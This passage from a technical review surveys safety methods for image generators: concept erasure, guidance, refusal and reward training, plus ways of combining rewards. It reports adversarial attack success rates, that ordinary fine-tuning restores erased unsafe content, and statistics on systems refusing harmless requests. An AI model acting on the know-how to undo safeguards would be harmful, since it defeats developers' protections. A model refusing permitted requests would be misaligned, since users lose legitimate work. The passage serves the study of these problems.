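Erasing a concept too strongly can also damage image quality. *Bi-Erasing* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2025) varied the erasure strength $\eta$ in ESD. As $\eta$ increased, the attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily, but above 1.0 FID rose sharply, which indicates worse images. At $\eta = 1.0$, the training target already shifts the model's prediction away from the concept by as much as prompting for the concept would shift it the other way. Larger values train the model toward predictions that the base model would seldom make for any picture. This result comes from one plotted curve for one older method, so 1.0 is a starting point for tuning rather than a general limit.

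Their explanation is that pushing away from a concept gives the model nothing to draw instead. Bi-Erasing adds a pull towards example pictures of a safe alternative. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, pushing alone reduced ASR from 0.91 to 0.48, pulling alone to 0.86, and both together to 0.57. Doing both gave the best FID of the three (15.48, against 15.87 for pushing alone), so compared with pushing alone it traded some safety for quality. The FID difference is unreliable, though, because what appears to be the same push-only run has an FID of 18.18 in another of the paper's tables. In the main results, the finished method had about the same FID as ESD (18.46 against 18.18) and a lower ASR under attack (63% against 76%).

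A limit on the push deals with the problem more directly. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, edit the cross-attention matrices, from $W_0$ to $W$, with two losses that stop acting once they have achieved enough. The push is

$$\max\big(\cos(W p_e,\,W_0 p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\;0\big),$$

which falls to zero when the target's new output is sufficiently different from its old one. The pull uses a generic concept $p_g$, such as "dressed person" for nudity:

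$$\max\Big(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\cos(W p_e,\,W_0 p_g)}{\cos(W_0 p_e,\,W_0 p_g)},\;0\Big).$$

Dividing by the original similarity makes $m_{\text{pull}}$ the percentage of that similarity to retain. In the paper's example, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", and "street performer" has a similarity of 0.4. With $m_{\text{pull}} = 0.8$, these may fall to 0.72 and 0.32. A fixed threshold of 0.72 would instead pull "street performer" towards "professional", though the two were never close. Another term holds the generic concept itself in place, and $m_{\text{push}}$ controls the trade-off between erasure and preservation.

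Chatthee and colleagues measured preservation with CMMD, which, like FID, measures the distance between two sets of images. They compared each edited model's pictures of everyday scenes with the base model's, so a lower CMMD means less unintended change. These are the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ASR from two adversarial tests, CCE and UnlearnDiff.

| Method | CMMD | ASR on CCE | ASR on UnlearnDiff |
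|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 13.94 | 69% | 92% |
| UCE | 4.05 | 79% | 92% |
| DUO | 6.44 | 1% | 47% |
| STEREO | 139.47 | 4% | 8% |
| Push–pull | 1.43 | 20% | 83% |

The push–pull method changed everyday pictures least, but it failed most of the time on UnlearnDiff. Only STEREO did well on both tests, but it damaged everyday pictures by far the most. These rates can't be compared with those from other papers. For ESD on UnlearnDiff, Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate of 3.7%, Chen and colleagues 76%, and Chatthee and colleagues 92%.

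The same study includes one of the few tests on a newer generator, FLUX (2024). The researchers erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse from the model, then used classifiers to check whether each was still recognisable.

| Method on FLUX | Target still detected | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33% | 268.42 |
| ESD | 0% | 1511.69 |
| Push–pull | 1% | 239.61 |

ESD removed all three targets but also changed Donald Duck substantially. The push–pull method erased the targets almost as completely and did the least damage. The trade-off therefore extends beyond the 2022 models, and it can be reduced there too. But the test covered only three concepts, and none was unsafe content, which people can request in far more ways than Mickey Mouse.

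### Harmless training can undo the edit

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, for example on a customer's house style. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasure survives further training. They fine-tuned eleven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on about 5,000 ordinary captioned photographs with no harmful content. Before and after fine-tuning, they generated images from harmful prompts and used two automatic classifiers to label them safe or unsafe. On 250 images, the classifiers wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the unsafe ones.

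The table shows six of the methods. Initial safety is the share of harmful prompts that gave a safe image before fine-tuning. The other columns give robustness scores for three ways of fine-tuning: changing all the denoiser's weights, changing only cross-attention, and training a small LoRA adapter. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means safety held up better.

| Method | Initial safety | All weights | Cross-attention | LoRA |
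|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 |

The robustness scores are useful only for ranking, because the formula printed in the paper can't have produced them. Under that formula, SalUn's score of 0.726 would imply a negative rate of harmful images after fine-tuning.

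A model's initial safety didn't predict how well that safety would survive fine-tuning. STEREO was among the safest models at the start and among the least robust after full fine-tuning, while RECE started out less safe but changed least. LoRA usually reduced safety the least of the fine-tuning methods, though not for AdvUnlearn. Alam and colleagues suggest that RECE's edits disturb the model's existing distribution less, but they didn't test that explanation.

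A developer who monitors only quality would not notice that ordinary training had brought the unsafe content back. After full fine-tuning, FID improved for all eleven methods, and CLIPScore rose or stayed the same. The training also repaired some of the harm that erasure had done to benign prompts.

Robustness depended heavily on the training data. STEREO scored 0.383 after training on everyday photographs but 0.960 after training on medical scans. Many everyday photographs show people, and in Kim and colleagues' tests STEREO had damaged the model's ability to draw people as well as nudity, so relearning to draw people may have restored both. This doesn't explain the result for AdvUnlearn, which had also lost people but scored only 0.289 even on the scans. Most methods scored lower with translated captions than with English ones. ESD's score fell from 0.684 to an average of 0.291 over Arabic,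 Spanish, French and Hindi.

Safety was also lost on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model whose denoiser is a transformer. After full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, ESD scored 0.559 and UCE scored 0.850, both somewhat lower than on version 1.5. The result is similar to that for the language models that answered harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples. Safety tests at release therefore cover only the released weights, and anyone who fine-tunes an erased model has to repeat them.

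## Safety by guidance, refusal and reward training

A developer can also make a generator safer without trying to remove a concept from it. Guidance and refusal don't change the weights, so later fine-tuning has no edit to undo, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch them off. Training with a safety reward changes the weights, but only to make safe images more likely. For harmless prompts, guidance can alter an image that needed no correction, refusal can return no image, and reward training can shift all of the model's output.

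### Steering each denoising step

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a method from 2023, adds a term to classifier-free guidance. As Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write it, the noise prediction becomes

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + \omega\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big) - \gamma \odot \big(\epsilon(h) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big),$$

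where $c$ is the user's prompt, $h$ is a list of unsafe keywords and $\omega$ is the usual guidance strength. The last bracket is the direction in which naming the harm would move the picture, and the formula subtracts it. The factor $\gamma$ has one value for each element of the latent and should be zero wherever the prompt isn't pushing towards the harm.

If $\gamma$ worked perfectly, SLD would not worsen images from harmless prompts. Kil and colleagues tested SLD's ability to prevent nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four strengths. The safety rate below is the share of 151 adversarial prompts that produced an acceptable image. CLIPScore and FID were calculated on images generated from everyday captions, with FID measured against the base model's own images.

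| Guidance | Safety rate | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.2% | 0.268 | – |
| SLD, weak | 25.2% | 0.264 | 11.09 |
| SLD, medium | 32.5% | 0.260 | 12.26 |
| SLD, strong | 58.9% | 0.252 | 14.56 |
| SLD, maximum | 67.5% | 0.244 | 18.46 |
| SAFREE | 70.9% | 0.264 | 8.96 |
| Example-based guidance | 97.4% | 0.263 | 6.31 |

SLD's weakest setting changed everyday pictures without blocking any more nudity, and each stronger setting changed them further. The last two methods, SAFREE and example-based guidance, were safer than SLD at its maximum and did less damage. When SAFREE detects a harmful prompt, it replaces the prompt's embedding $p$ with $(I - P_h)\,p$, where $P_h$ projects onto the subspace of unsafe words. This removes only the part of the prompt that overlaps with those words. Example-based guidance is Kil and colleagues' own method.

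### Conflicts between categories of harm

Developers usually want to block several kinds of harm, and they typically put all the keywords into one list. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that this can make guidance much weaker. They applied SLD to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different keywords and measured the share of harmful images.

| Keywords in SLD | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
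|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate + sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For example, suppose the direction for sexual content is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for hate is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting the hate direction moves the prediction by $(0.6, -0.8)$, which is 0.6 towards sexual content. The average of the two directions is $(0.2, 0.4)$, and subtracting it removes only a fifth as much sexual content as subtracting the sexual content direction alone. A real model processes all the keywords as one text, so it doesn't average the directions exactly, but Xiang and colleagues found a similar weakening when they split the combined direction into its parts.

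The conflict depends on the prompt. On violent prompts, every direction helped, and "hate" and "sexual content" together worked better than either alone. Adding categories is therefore not always harmful, but a developer can't assume a longer list is safer.

Xiang and colleagues respond by choosing one category at every denoising step. They compute the harm direction $g_i = \epsilon(h_i) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$ for each category $i$ and the prompt's direction $g_p = \epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$. SLD then uses only the category whose direction has the largest cosine similarity to $g_p$.

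The SAFREE version uses the category whose projection removes the most from the prompt's embedding. With seven categories, the SLD version needs nine network predictions per step, while ordinary SLD needs three. The table gives rates of harmful output on two sets of unsafe prompts and image scores on 1,000 everyday captions.

| Method | Harmful, I2P | Harmful, T2VSafetyBench | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
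| None (base model) | 42.2% | 58.3% | 31.43 | – |
| SLD | 12.7% | 25.2% | 29.22 | 52.11 |
| SLD with selection | 10.2% | 9.8% | 29.36 | 52.00 |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 30.53 | 43.78 |
| SAFREE with selection | 18.9% | 37.5% | 30.35 | 46.25 |

Selection made SLD much safer on T2VSafetyBench but recovered only 0.14 of the 2.21 CLIPScore points that SLD had lost. With SAFREE, both image scores got slightly worse. So conflict between categories mainly reduces safety, and resolving it does little to improve results on harmless prompts.

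Having GPT-4o pick the category once, before generation, achieved most of the improvement on T2VSafetyBench, lowering SLD's harmful rate to 12.3%. But on another set it raised the rate from 15.7% to 20.1%, while selecting the category at every step lowered it to 9.8%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the increase to misclassified prompts and the inability to change category during generation.

### Seven categories at once

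Example-based guidance divides each category into narrower concepts, such as "naked body" and "sexual acts". Each has example phrases and images, and a safe alternative such as "clothed person". The method waits until the cosine between the prompt's direction and the category's direction passes a threshold. It then uses attention maps to assign each location in the latent to at most one concept $f$, with mask $M_f$, and adds

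$$s \sum_f M_f \odot \big(d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

to the noise prediction, where $d_f^{\text{safe}}$ and $d_f^{\text{harm}}$ are the directions of the safe alternative and the harm, and $s$ sets the strength. Only one concept acts at each location, so the directions can't cancel there.

Waiting to steer improves quality as well as safety. When Kil and colleagues removed the threshold and steered at every step, the average safety rate fell from 73.6% to 63.8% and CLIPScore fell from 0.255 to 0.240.

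They compared blocking one category at a time with blocking all seven together, using 60 prompts per category. The figures are average safety rates.

| Method | One category at a time | All seven together |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFREE | 54.5% | 41.9% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 57.6% | 50.0% |
| Example-based guidance | 73.6% | 73.1% |

Kil and colleagues attribute SAFREE's drop largely to collapsed images that no longer showed anything relevant, although it looks like the cancellation that Xiang and colleagues describe. Nearly two thirds of the drop comes from the "shocking" category, where the rate fell from 81.7% to 25.0%.

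Adding the other keywords improved SLD on average, which seems to contradict the result for sexual prompts above. Differences between categories partly explain this. The added keywords lowered SLD's safety rate for sexual content and violence, where the matching keywords alone had worked well, and raised it for self-harm and harassment, where they had worked badly. Example-based guidance had a steady average, but its safety rate fell from 98.3% to 88.3% for sexual content and rose from 46.7% to 65.0% for illegal activity.

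The two papers also measure safety differently. Xiang and colleagues call an image harmful if either of two classifiers flags it. Kil and colleagues found that these classifiers often classify meaningless noise as safe, so some of the low harmful rates in Xiang and colleagues' tests may come from ruined images. Kil and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model sort images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant, and they count the first two as acceptable. The model's labels matched those of human annotators on 82.6% of images overall but only 70.0% for harassment.

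Kil and colleagues measured their scores on everyday captions while blocking only nudity. The scores could be worse when blocking seven categories, because a harmless prompt could trigger the threshold for any of them.

### Widening what to erase and what to keep

A list of unsafe words is never complete, but a longer list is more likely to overlap with harmless concepts. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) therefore expands the set of concepts to erase and the set to retain together. The method needs no training, though it is close to weight editing because it applies a fixed projection inside the cross-attention layers.

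They go through the text encoder's whole vocabulary and rank the words by how similarly they and the target steer denoising. CLIP then checks sample images for the top-ranked words, and those that really show the target form the erase set. All other words form the retain set, about 40,000 on average. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the retained directions, and those of $E$ are the directions to erase, the method replaces $E$ with

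$$E' = \text{orth}\big((I - RR^{\top})E\big)$$

and multiplies the information from each word by $I - E'E'^{\top}$. Here "orth" makes the remaining directions perpendicular and of length 1.

If the target's direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a harmless concept lies along $(1, 0)$, erasing the target directly would turn the harmless concept into $(0.36, -0.48)$. The protected version erases only $(0, 1)$, which leaves the harmless concept intact but reduces the target only to $(0.8, 0)$, 80% of its original length. Protection can therefore weaken erasure when the target and the protected concept overlap. The vectors in these layers have at most 1,280 entries, so the formula can't use 40,000 independent directions, and protecting every possible direction would leave nothing to erase. Presumably a much smaller set of directions represents the retained words.

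Saha and colleagues look for unsafe prompts outside the vocabulary by repeatedly searching for an embedding that brings the target back. They add the embedding's direction if enough of it lies outside the retained directions. The table shows how much the vocabulary search, protection and expansion each contributed to erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Version | ASR on CCE | ASR on UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIPScore |
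|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.85% | 82.15% | 14.23 | 31.36 |
| Search only | 22.00% | 25.00% | 15.15 | 30.80 |
| Search + protection | 24.00% | 27.00% | 14.70 | 31.05 |
| Search + expansion | 4.20% | 6.20% | 15.20 | 30.70 |
| All three | 3.41% | 5.41% | 14.24 | 31.30 |

The vocabulary search alone produced most of the safety gain. Expansion then stopped most of the attacks that still worked, and adding protection to the search and expansion restored the image scores without making attacks easier. These results support widening both sets. Expansion also improved FID when protection was already in place, which is odd because expansion removes more from the model. Some of that improvement may be due to chance.

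### Refusing harmless requests

Refusal leaves the images it allows unchanged, so its drawback is that it also blocks some harmless requests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as one about using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft, and 1,785 harmful ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, wrote and screened the prompts. The researchers then kept harmless prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse, so refusal rates on them should be much higher than on everyday requests.

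Five systems, including two versions of DALL-E 3, were tested on the harmful prompts and up to 1,800 of the harmless ones. A response counted as safe if it was a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models judged harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
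| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, web | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The rank correlation between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones was 0.898. Subject matter probably accounts for some of this correlation, because Cheng and colleagues plot each system separately for four broad groups of harm, and most systems refuse more sexual requests than copyright requests whether or not the prompts are harmful. Ranking only the five averages in the table gives a correlation of 0.70.

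Better filtering can block more harmful prompts while refusing fewer harmless ones. DALL-E 3's API refused slightly more harmful prompts than FLUX1.1-Pro and about half as many harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the API and web versions of DALL-E 3 share the same filters, so comparing them comes closer to showing the effect of strictness alone. The web version refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the API did, and 33 points more of the harmless ones.

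Some filters seem to react to words more than to meaning. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones, and DALL-E 3's web version also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. One system refused to design a video game scene about smuggling heroin but accepted a request for a realistic picture of smugglers planning their routes. Some refusals of "harmless" prompts were justified, however, since 5% to 11% of these prompts, depending on the system, produced images that the vision-language models judged harmful.

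Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals, but the images often no longer matched what the user had asked for. For harmless prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

These systems date from 2023 and 2024, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports that GPT-5 avoided harmful output more often than Gemini 2.5, mostly by refusing, but the comparison covers only harmful requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of tools for interactive fiction, reports that GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, which shows that the problem persists, though one case can't show how common it is.

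### A reward that redirects unsafe prompts

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless prompts similar to GenEval's. They scored images with HPSv2, which measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the image. With the original prompt embedding, HPSv2 would reward explicit images for explicit prompts, so they altered the embedding before scoring.

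They first embed five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and three phrases describing sexual content. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction $v$. A prompt with embedding $z$ counts as unsafe if $z \cdot v < 0$, and its embedding is then replaced in the reward by

$$z' = \frac{z + \alpha v}{\lVert z + \alpha v\rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The generator still receives the original prompt. It draws a group of images, 16 in the main experiments, and GRPO makes those closest to $z'$ more likely, with a KL penalty limiting the change. Harmless prompts keep their ordinary embedding. (The paper's pseudocode omits the check and steers every prompt, which would also alter the reward on harmless ones.)

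Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and an unsafe prompt has the embedding $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Without steering, an explicit picture with the same embedding scores 1.0 and a clothed version at $(0, 1)$ scores 0.8. Steering moves the prompt's embedding to about $(-0.12, 0.99)$. The explicit picture then scores 0.87 and the clothed one 0.99, so training favours the clothed picture while still rewarding the rest of the prompt's content. In this simple geometry, steering makes the clothed picture score higher only if the prompt's unsafe component is smaller than 0.8, so a more extreme prompt would need a larger $\alpha$.

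On I2P, the number of nude body parts that a detector found fell from 646 to 31, and the share of images that were inappropriate in any way fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. The paper's abstract gives the 18.07% alongside 15 detections, but the 15 comes from another variant, which left 33.43% of images inappropriate.

### Where the GenEval gain came from

The GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Kumar and colleagues present this as evidence that their method improves safety without reducing capability. They also trained a version on the nudity prompts alone.

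| GenEval category | Base model | Nudity prompts only | Nudity + harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 97.81% | 96.88% | 99.06% |
| Two objects | 39.65% | 43.94% | 61.36% |
| Counting | 31.56% | 35.00% | 30.00% |
| Colours | 74.73% | 78.19% | 76.33% |
| Position | 3.00% | 4.00% | 9.75% |
| Matching colours to objects | 5.75% | 6.75% | 10.50% |
| Overall | 42.08% | 44.12% | 47.83% |

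About two thirds of the overall gain appeared only when training included the harmless prompts. Those prompts train the model in the skills that GenEval tests, and the largest improvement was in drawing two objects.

The version trained only on nudity prompts is better evidence that safety training needn't harm utility. Its gain of 2.04 points is too small to be certain, since the standard error of the difference is roughly one point if the images are independent, but there is no sign of a loss. Part of the reason is that even on unsafe prompts, the reward favours images that match the rest of the description, so it trains prompt following as well as safety.

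Another run used more than 30,000 varied safety prompts, apparently without the GenEval-style ones, and reached 48.8% on GenEval. Prompts that resemble the test may therefore be unnecessary if the training prompts are varied enough. None of these runs had a control with the same amount of training and no safety steering, so they don't show how much the steering affected the score. If training on harmless prompts alone had brought GenEval to 52%, for example, safety steering would have lowered it by a few points.

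Including harmless prompts in training doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its utility, either. When Kumar and colleagues kept these prompts but replaced the anchor phrases with a larger, more varied set, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. When they used no harmless prompts and a reward that only penalised similarity to unsafe prompts, with no safe target, CLIPScore fell from 27.07 to 23.31 and the model produced structureless images. Training on nudity prompts alone did no such damage with the steered reward, so the purely negative reward was probably the main cause, not the lack of harmless prompts.

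The successful method worsened FID on everyday captions from 37.35 to 52.28, compared with 40.73 for ESD and 37.41 for UCE, two weight-editing methods. CLIPScore hardly changed. Kumar and colleagues attribute the higher FID to training on generated images and argue that it doesn't mean the pictures look worse. That may be right, but preference training with a related scorer made FLUX's images glossier and less varied.

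The mix of prompts also affects safety. Kumar and colleagues used a different reward, based on a safety-trained version of CLIP, and varied the number of harmless prompts while keeping the 1,900 unsafe ones. The average nudity score on unsafe prompts was 0.700 with 2,000 harmless prompts, 0.246 with 7,000 and 0.816 with 100,000, compared with 0.99 for the base model. Too many harmless prompts can apparently dilute the safety training.

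## Combining several rewards into one training signal

GRPO and DiffusionNFT need one number per image, and DPO needs one winner per pair, so a developer with several rewards has to combine them before training. Developers usually use a weighted sum, $R = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots$, where the weights determine how much gain in one reward offsets a loss in another. If preference has weight 1 and faithfulness has weight 2, a one-point gain in faithfulness offsets a two-point loss in preference.

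### Equal weights and unequal influence

Equal weights look neutral, but they give more influence to whichever reward varies more. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within a group of images, $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the sum, and $z_k$ the advantage that reward $k$ would give on its own. With two rewards, the advantage from the weighted sum is

$$A = \frac{w_1\sigma_1}{\sigma_R}\,z_1 + \frac{w_2\sigma_2}{\sigma_R}\,z_2.$$

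A reward's influence depends on its weight times its spread, $w_k\sigma_k$. Suppose a model generates four images for one prompt, and the more attractive images leave out more of the requested content.

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Preference advantage | Faithfulness advantage | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |
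| B | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 0 |

The preference reward has ten times the spread of the faithfulness reward, and summing the two gives exactly the same advantages as using preference alone. Normalising each reward separately removes the difference in scale, but the two sets of advantages then cancel, so the generator learns nothing from this prompt.

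Changing the weights in the raw sum doesn't produce a compromise here. With a faithfulness weight of 9, the sums are 7.6, 7.4, 7.2 and 7.0, and dividing by their small standard deviation restores the same advantages as before. Any weight below 10 gives the same result, and any weight above 10, such as 11, reverses the advantages at full strength.

Real scorers also differ widely in spread. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of 0.105 for an aesthetic score, 0.046 for CLIPScore, 0.013 for HPS and 0.009 for PickScore on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the four scores were uncorrelated, the aesthetic score would account for 82% of the variance of their unweighted sum.

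### Two faults of adding before normalising

Adding rewards together discards the information about how much each one contributed. An image with 0.9 for preference and 0.3 for faithfulness gets the same advantage as one with 0.6 for each. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition in *BalCapRL*, a method for training image captioners, that when the competing outputs are fixed, an output's advantage depends only on the sum of its rewards.

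Dividing by the group's standard deviation loses even more information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one output earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both.

The second fault comes from the shared standard deviation, which with weights of 1 satisfies

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\,\text{Cov}(r_1, r_2).$$

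When the rewards conflict, their covariance is negative and $\sigma_R$ shrinks. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, point out that dividing by $\sigma_R$ then magnifies noise. Suppose four images have preference scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and true faithfulness of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so every sum should be 1. If the faithfulness scores are off by 0.01, at 0.21, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.79, the sums become 1.01, 0.99, 1.01 and 0.99, and the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training then favours the first and third images only because of scoring errors, and as strongly as if they were really better.

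### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, reverses the order. For each prompt it computes the usual GRPO advantage $A_k$ separately for every reward, and only then adds them:

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad \hat A = \frac{A - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}.$$

The last step takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts. It keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

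In the pass-or-fail example, passing both tests now gives twice the advantage of passing one. In the noisy example, no advantage exceeds 0.06 in absolute value before the last step. The advantages stay small after that step as long as most other prompts in the batch have less severe conflicts.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO only on language models. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with ordinary GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs had the correct format with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did worse on both measures, with 29.3% accuracy and no outputs in the correct format.

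GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, scored 29.4% on competition mathematics when trained with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. GRPO scored 23.1% with the same rewards. Before this training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were over the length limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. Separate normalisation avoided most of the accuracy loss that came with shorter answers under GRPO.

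### GDPO in image training

*CrossTimeEdit* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO within Flow-GRPO to train an image editor. The editor takes a recent street photograph and an instruction, and produces the street as it looked about ten years earlier. A Gemini model grades each result out of 10 on following the instruction, preserving the rest of the scene, and visual quality. These three scores are weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, both in training and in the overall score.

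| Version | Instruction | Preservation | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.96 | 8.01 | 6.86 | 6.80 |
| Supervised training only | 6.92 | 6.70 | 6.54 | 6.76 |
| + rewards added, then normalised | 8.15 | 7.43 | 7.43 | 7.76 |
| + rewards normalised, then added (GDPO) | 7.95 | 8.26 | 7.63 | 7.96 |

GDPO lost 0.20 points on instructions and gained 0.83 on preservation. Lu and colleagues explain that without GDPO, the reward with the largest variance could dominate the update. But dividing each reward by its own spread also changes the effective weights, so a raw sum with a lower weight on instructions might have achieved a similar balance. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this reweighting from the effect of keeping one reward from dominating.

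The same Gemini model supplied the rewards and the final grades. In a human study, preferences among several models correlated positively with the overall grades. This supports the grader in general, but not necessarily the small differences in grades between these versions.

*APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO to train a small language model that rewrites the user's prompt, while the image generator's weights stay fixed. The rewards are the scores of images generated from the rewritten prompt. Training therefore can't cause interference inside the generator, although a rewritten prompt can still favour one objective over another.

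### What separate normalisation cannot fix

GDPO still reduces several rewards to one number. Within a group, two images with the same weighted total of normalised rewards get the same advantage. GDPO therefore changes which mixtures of rewards are treated as equal, but different mixtures can still get the same advantage, as all four images in the first table do.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Each output's rewards sum to 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but the second set of advantages is the exact negative of the first, so with equal weights they cancel and each output's total advantage is again zero.

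A trivial difference in one reward can also outweigh a large one in another. Suppose the four images keep their preference scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2, but their faithfulness scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. The last image's faithfulness advantage is 1.73, which outweighs its preference advantage of −1.34. Training then makes the least attractive image more likely because of a 0.01 difference in faithfulness, which would barely have changed a raw sum. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value for the standard deviation, but this helps only if the minimum is larger than the scorer's usual errors.

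Rewards on the same scale can still improve at different rates, as the equal-weight pilot in *From Competition to Synergy* showed, because some are easier to raise. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their models learned to give short answers within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong mathematics answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

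Ordinary GRPO is slow to respond to smaller reward weights partly because it divides by the standard deviation. If all the outputs for a prompt tie on correctness, only length varies, and the division cancels the length reward's weight completely. In image training, a preference reward with a weight of 0.01 would likewise act at full strength whenever every image passed the object check. GDPO keeps the weight in such cases, but it was also slow to respond to smaller weights, so there must be another cause.

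Their remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GDPO and received a length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on the same mathematics test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the weight on the length reward steadily relaxed the length limit. An image generator could similarly receive its preference reward only for images that pass a faithfulness threshold, which would be a stricter rule than the veto Ban and colleagues used against garbled lettering.

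### Preference pairs with a mixed result

DPO has a similar problem, even though it doesn't explicitly add rewards together. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog with a red ball. One image is beautiful but has no ball, the other is plain but shows both, and the voter picks the first. On this pair, DPO teaches the generator to leave out the ball.

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reward conflict. It reports the correlations between people's votes and four automatic scorers on its training data: 0.26 for PickScore, 0.13 for CLIPScore, 0.10 for HPSv2 and 0.01 for the aesthetic score. The last figure shows only that votes and aesthetic scores are almost unrelated, though the paper presents it as evidence of conflict. Training on these votes would favor the less aesthetic image about as often as the more aesthetic one,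 so the effects on aesthetics would roughly cancel. Ordinary DPO can still improve faithfulness if the preferred images are more faithful on average.

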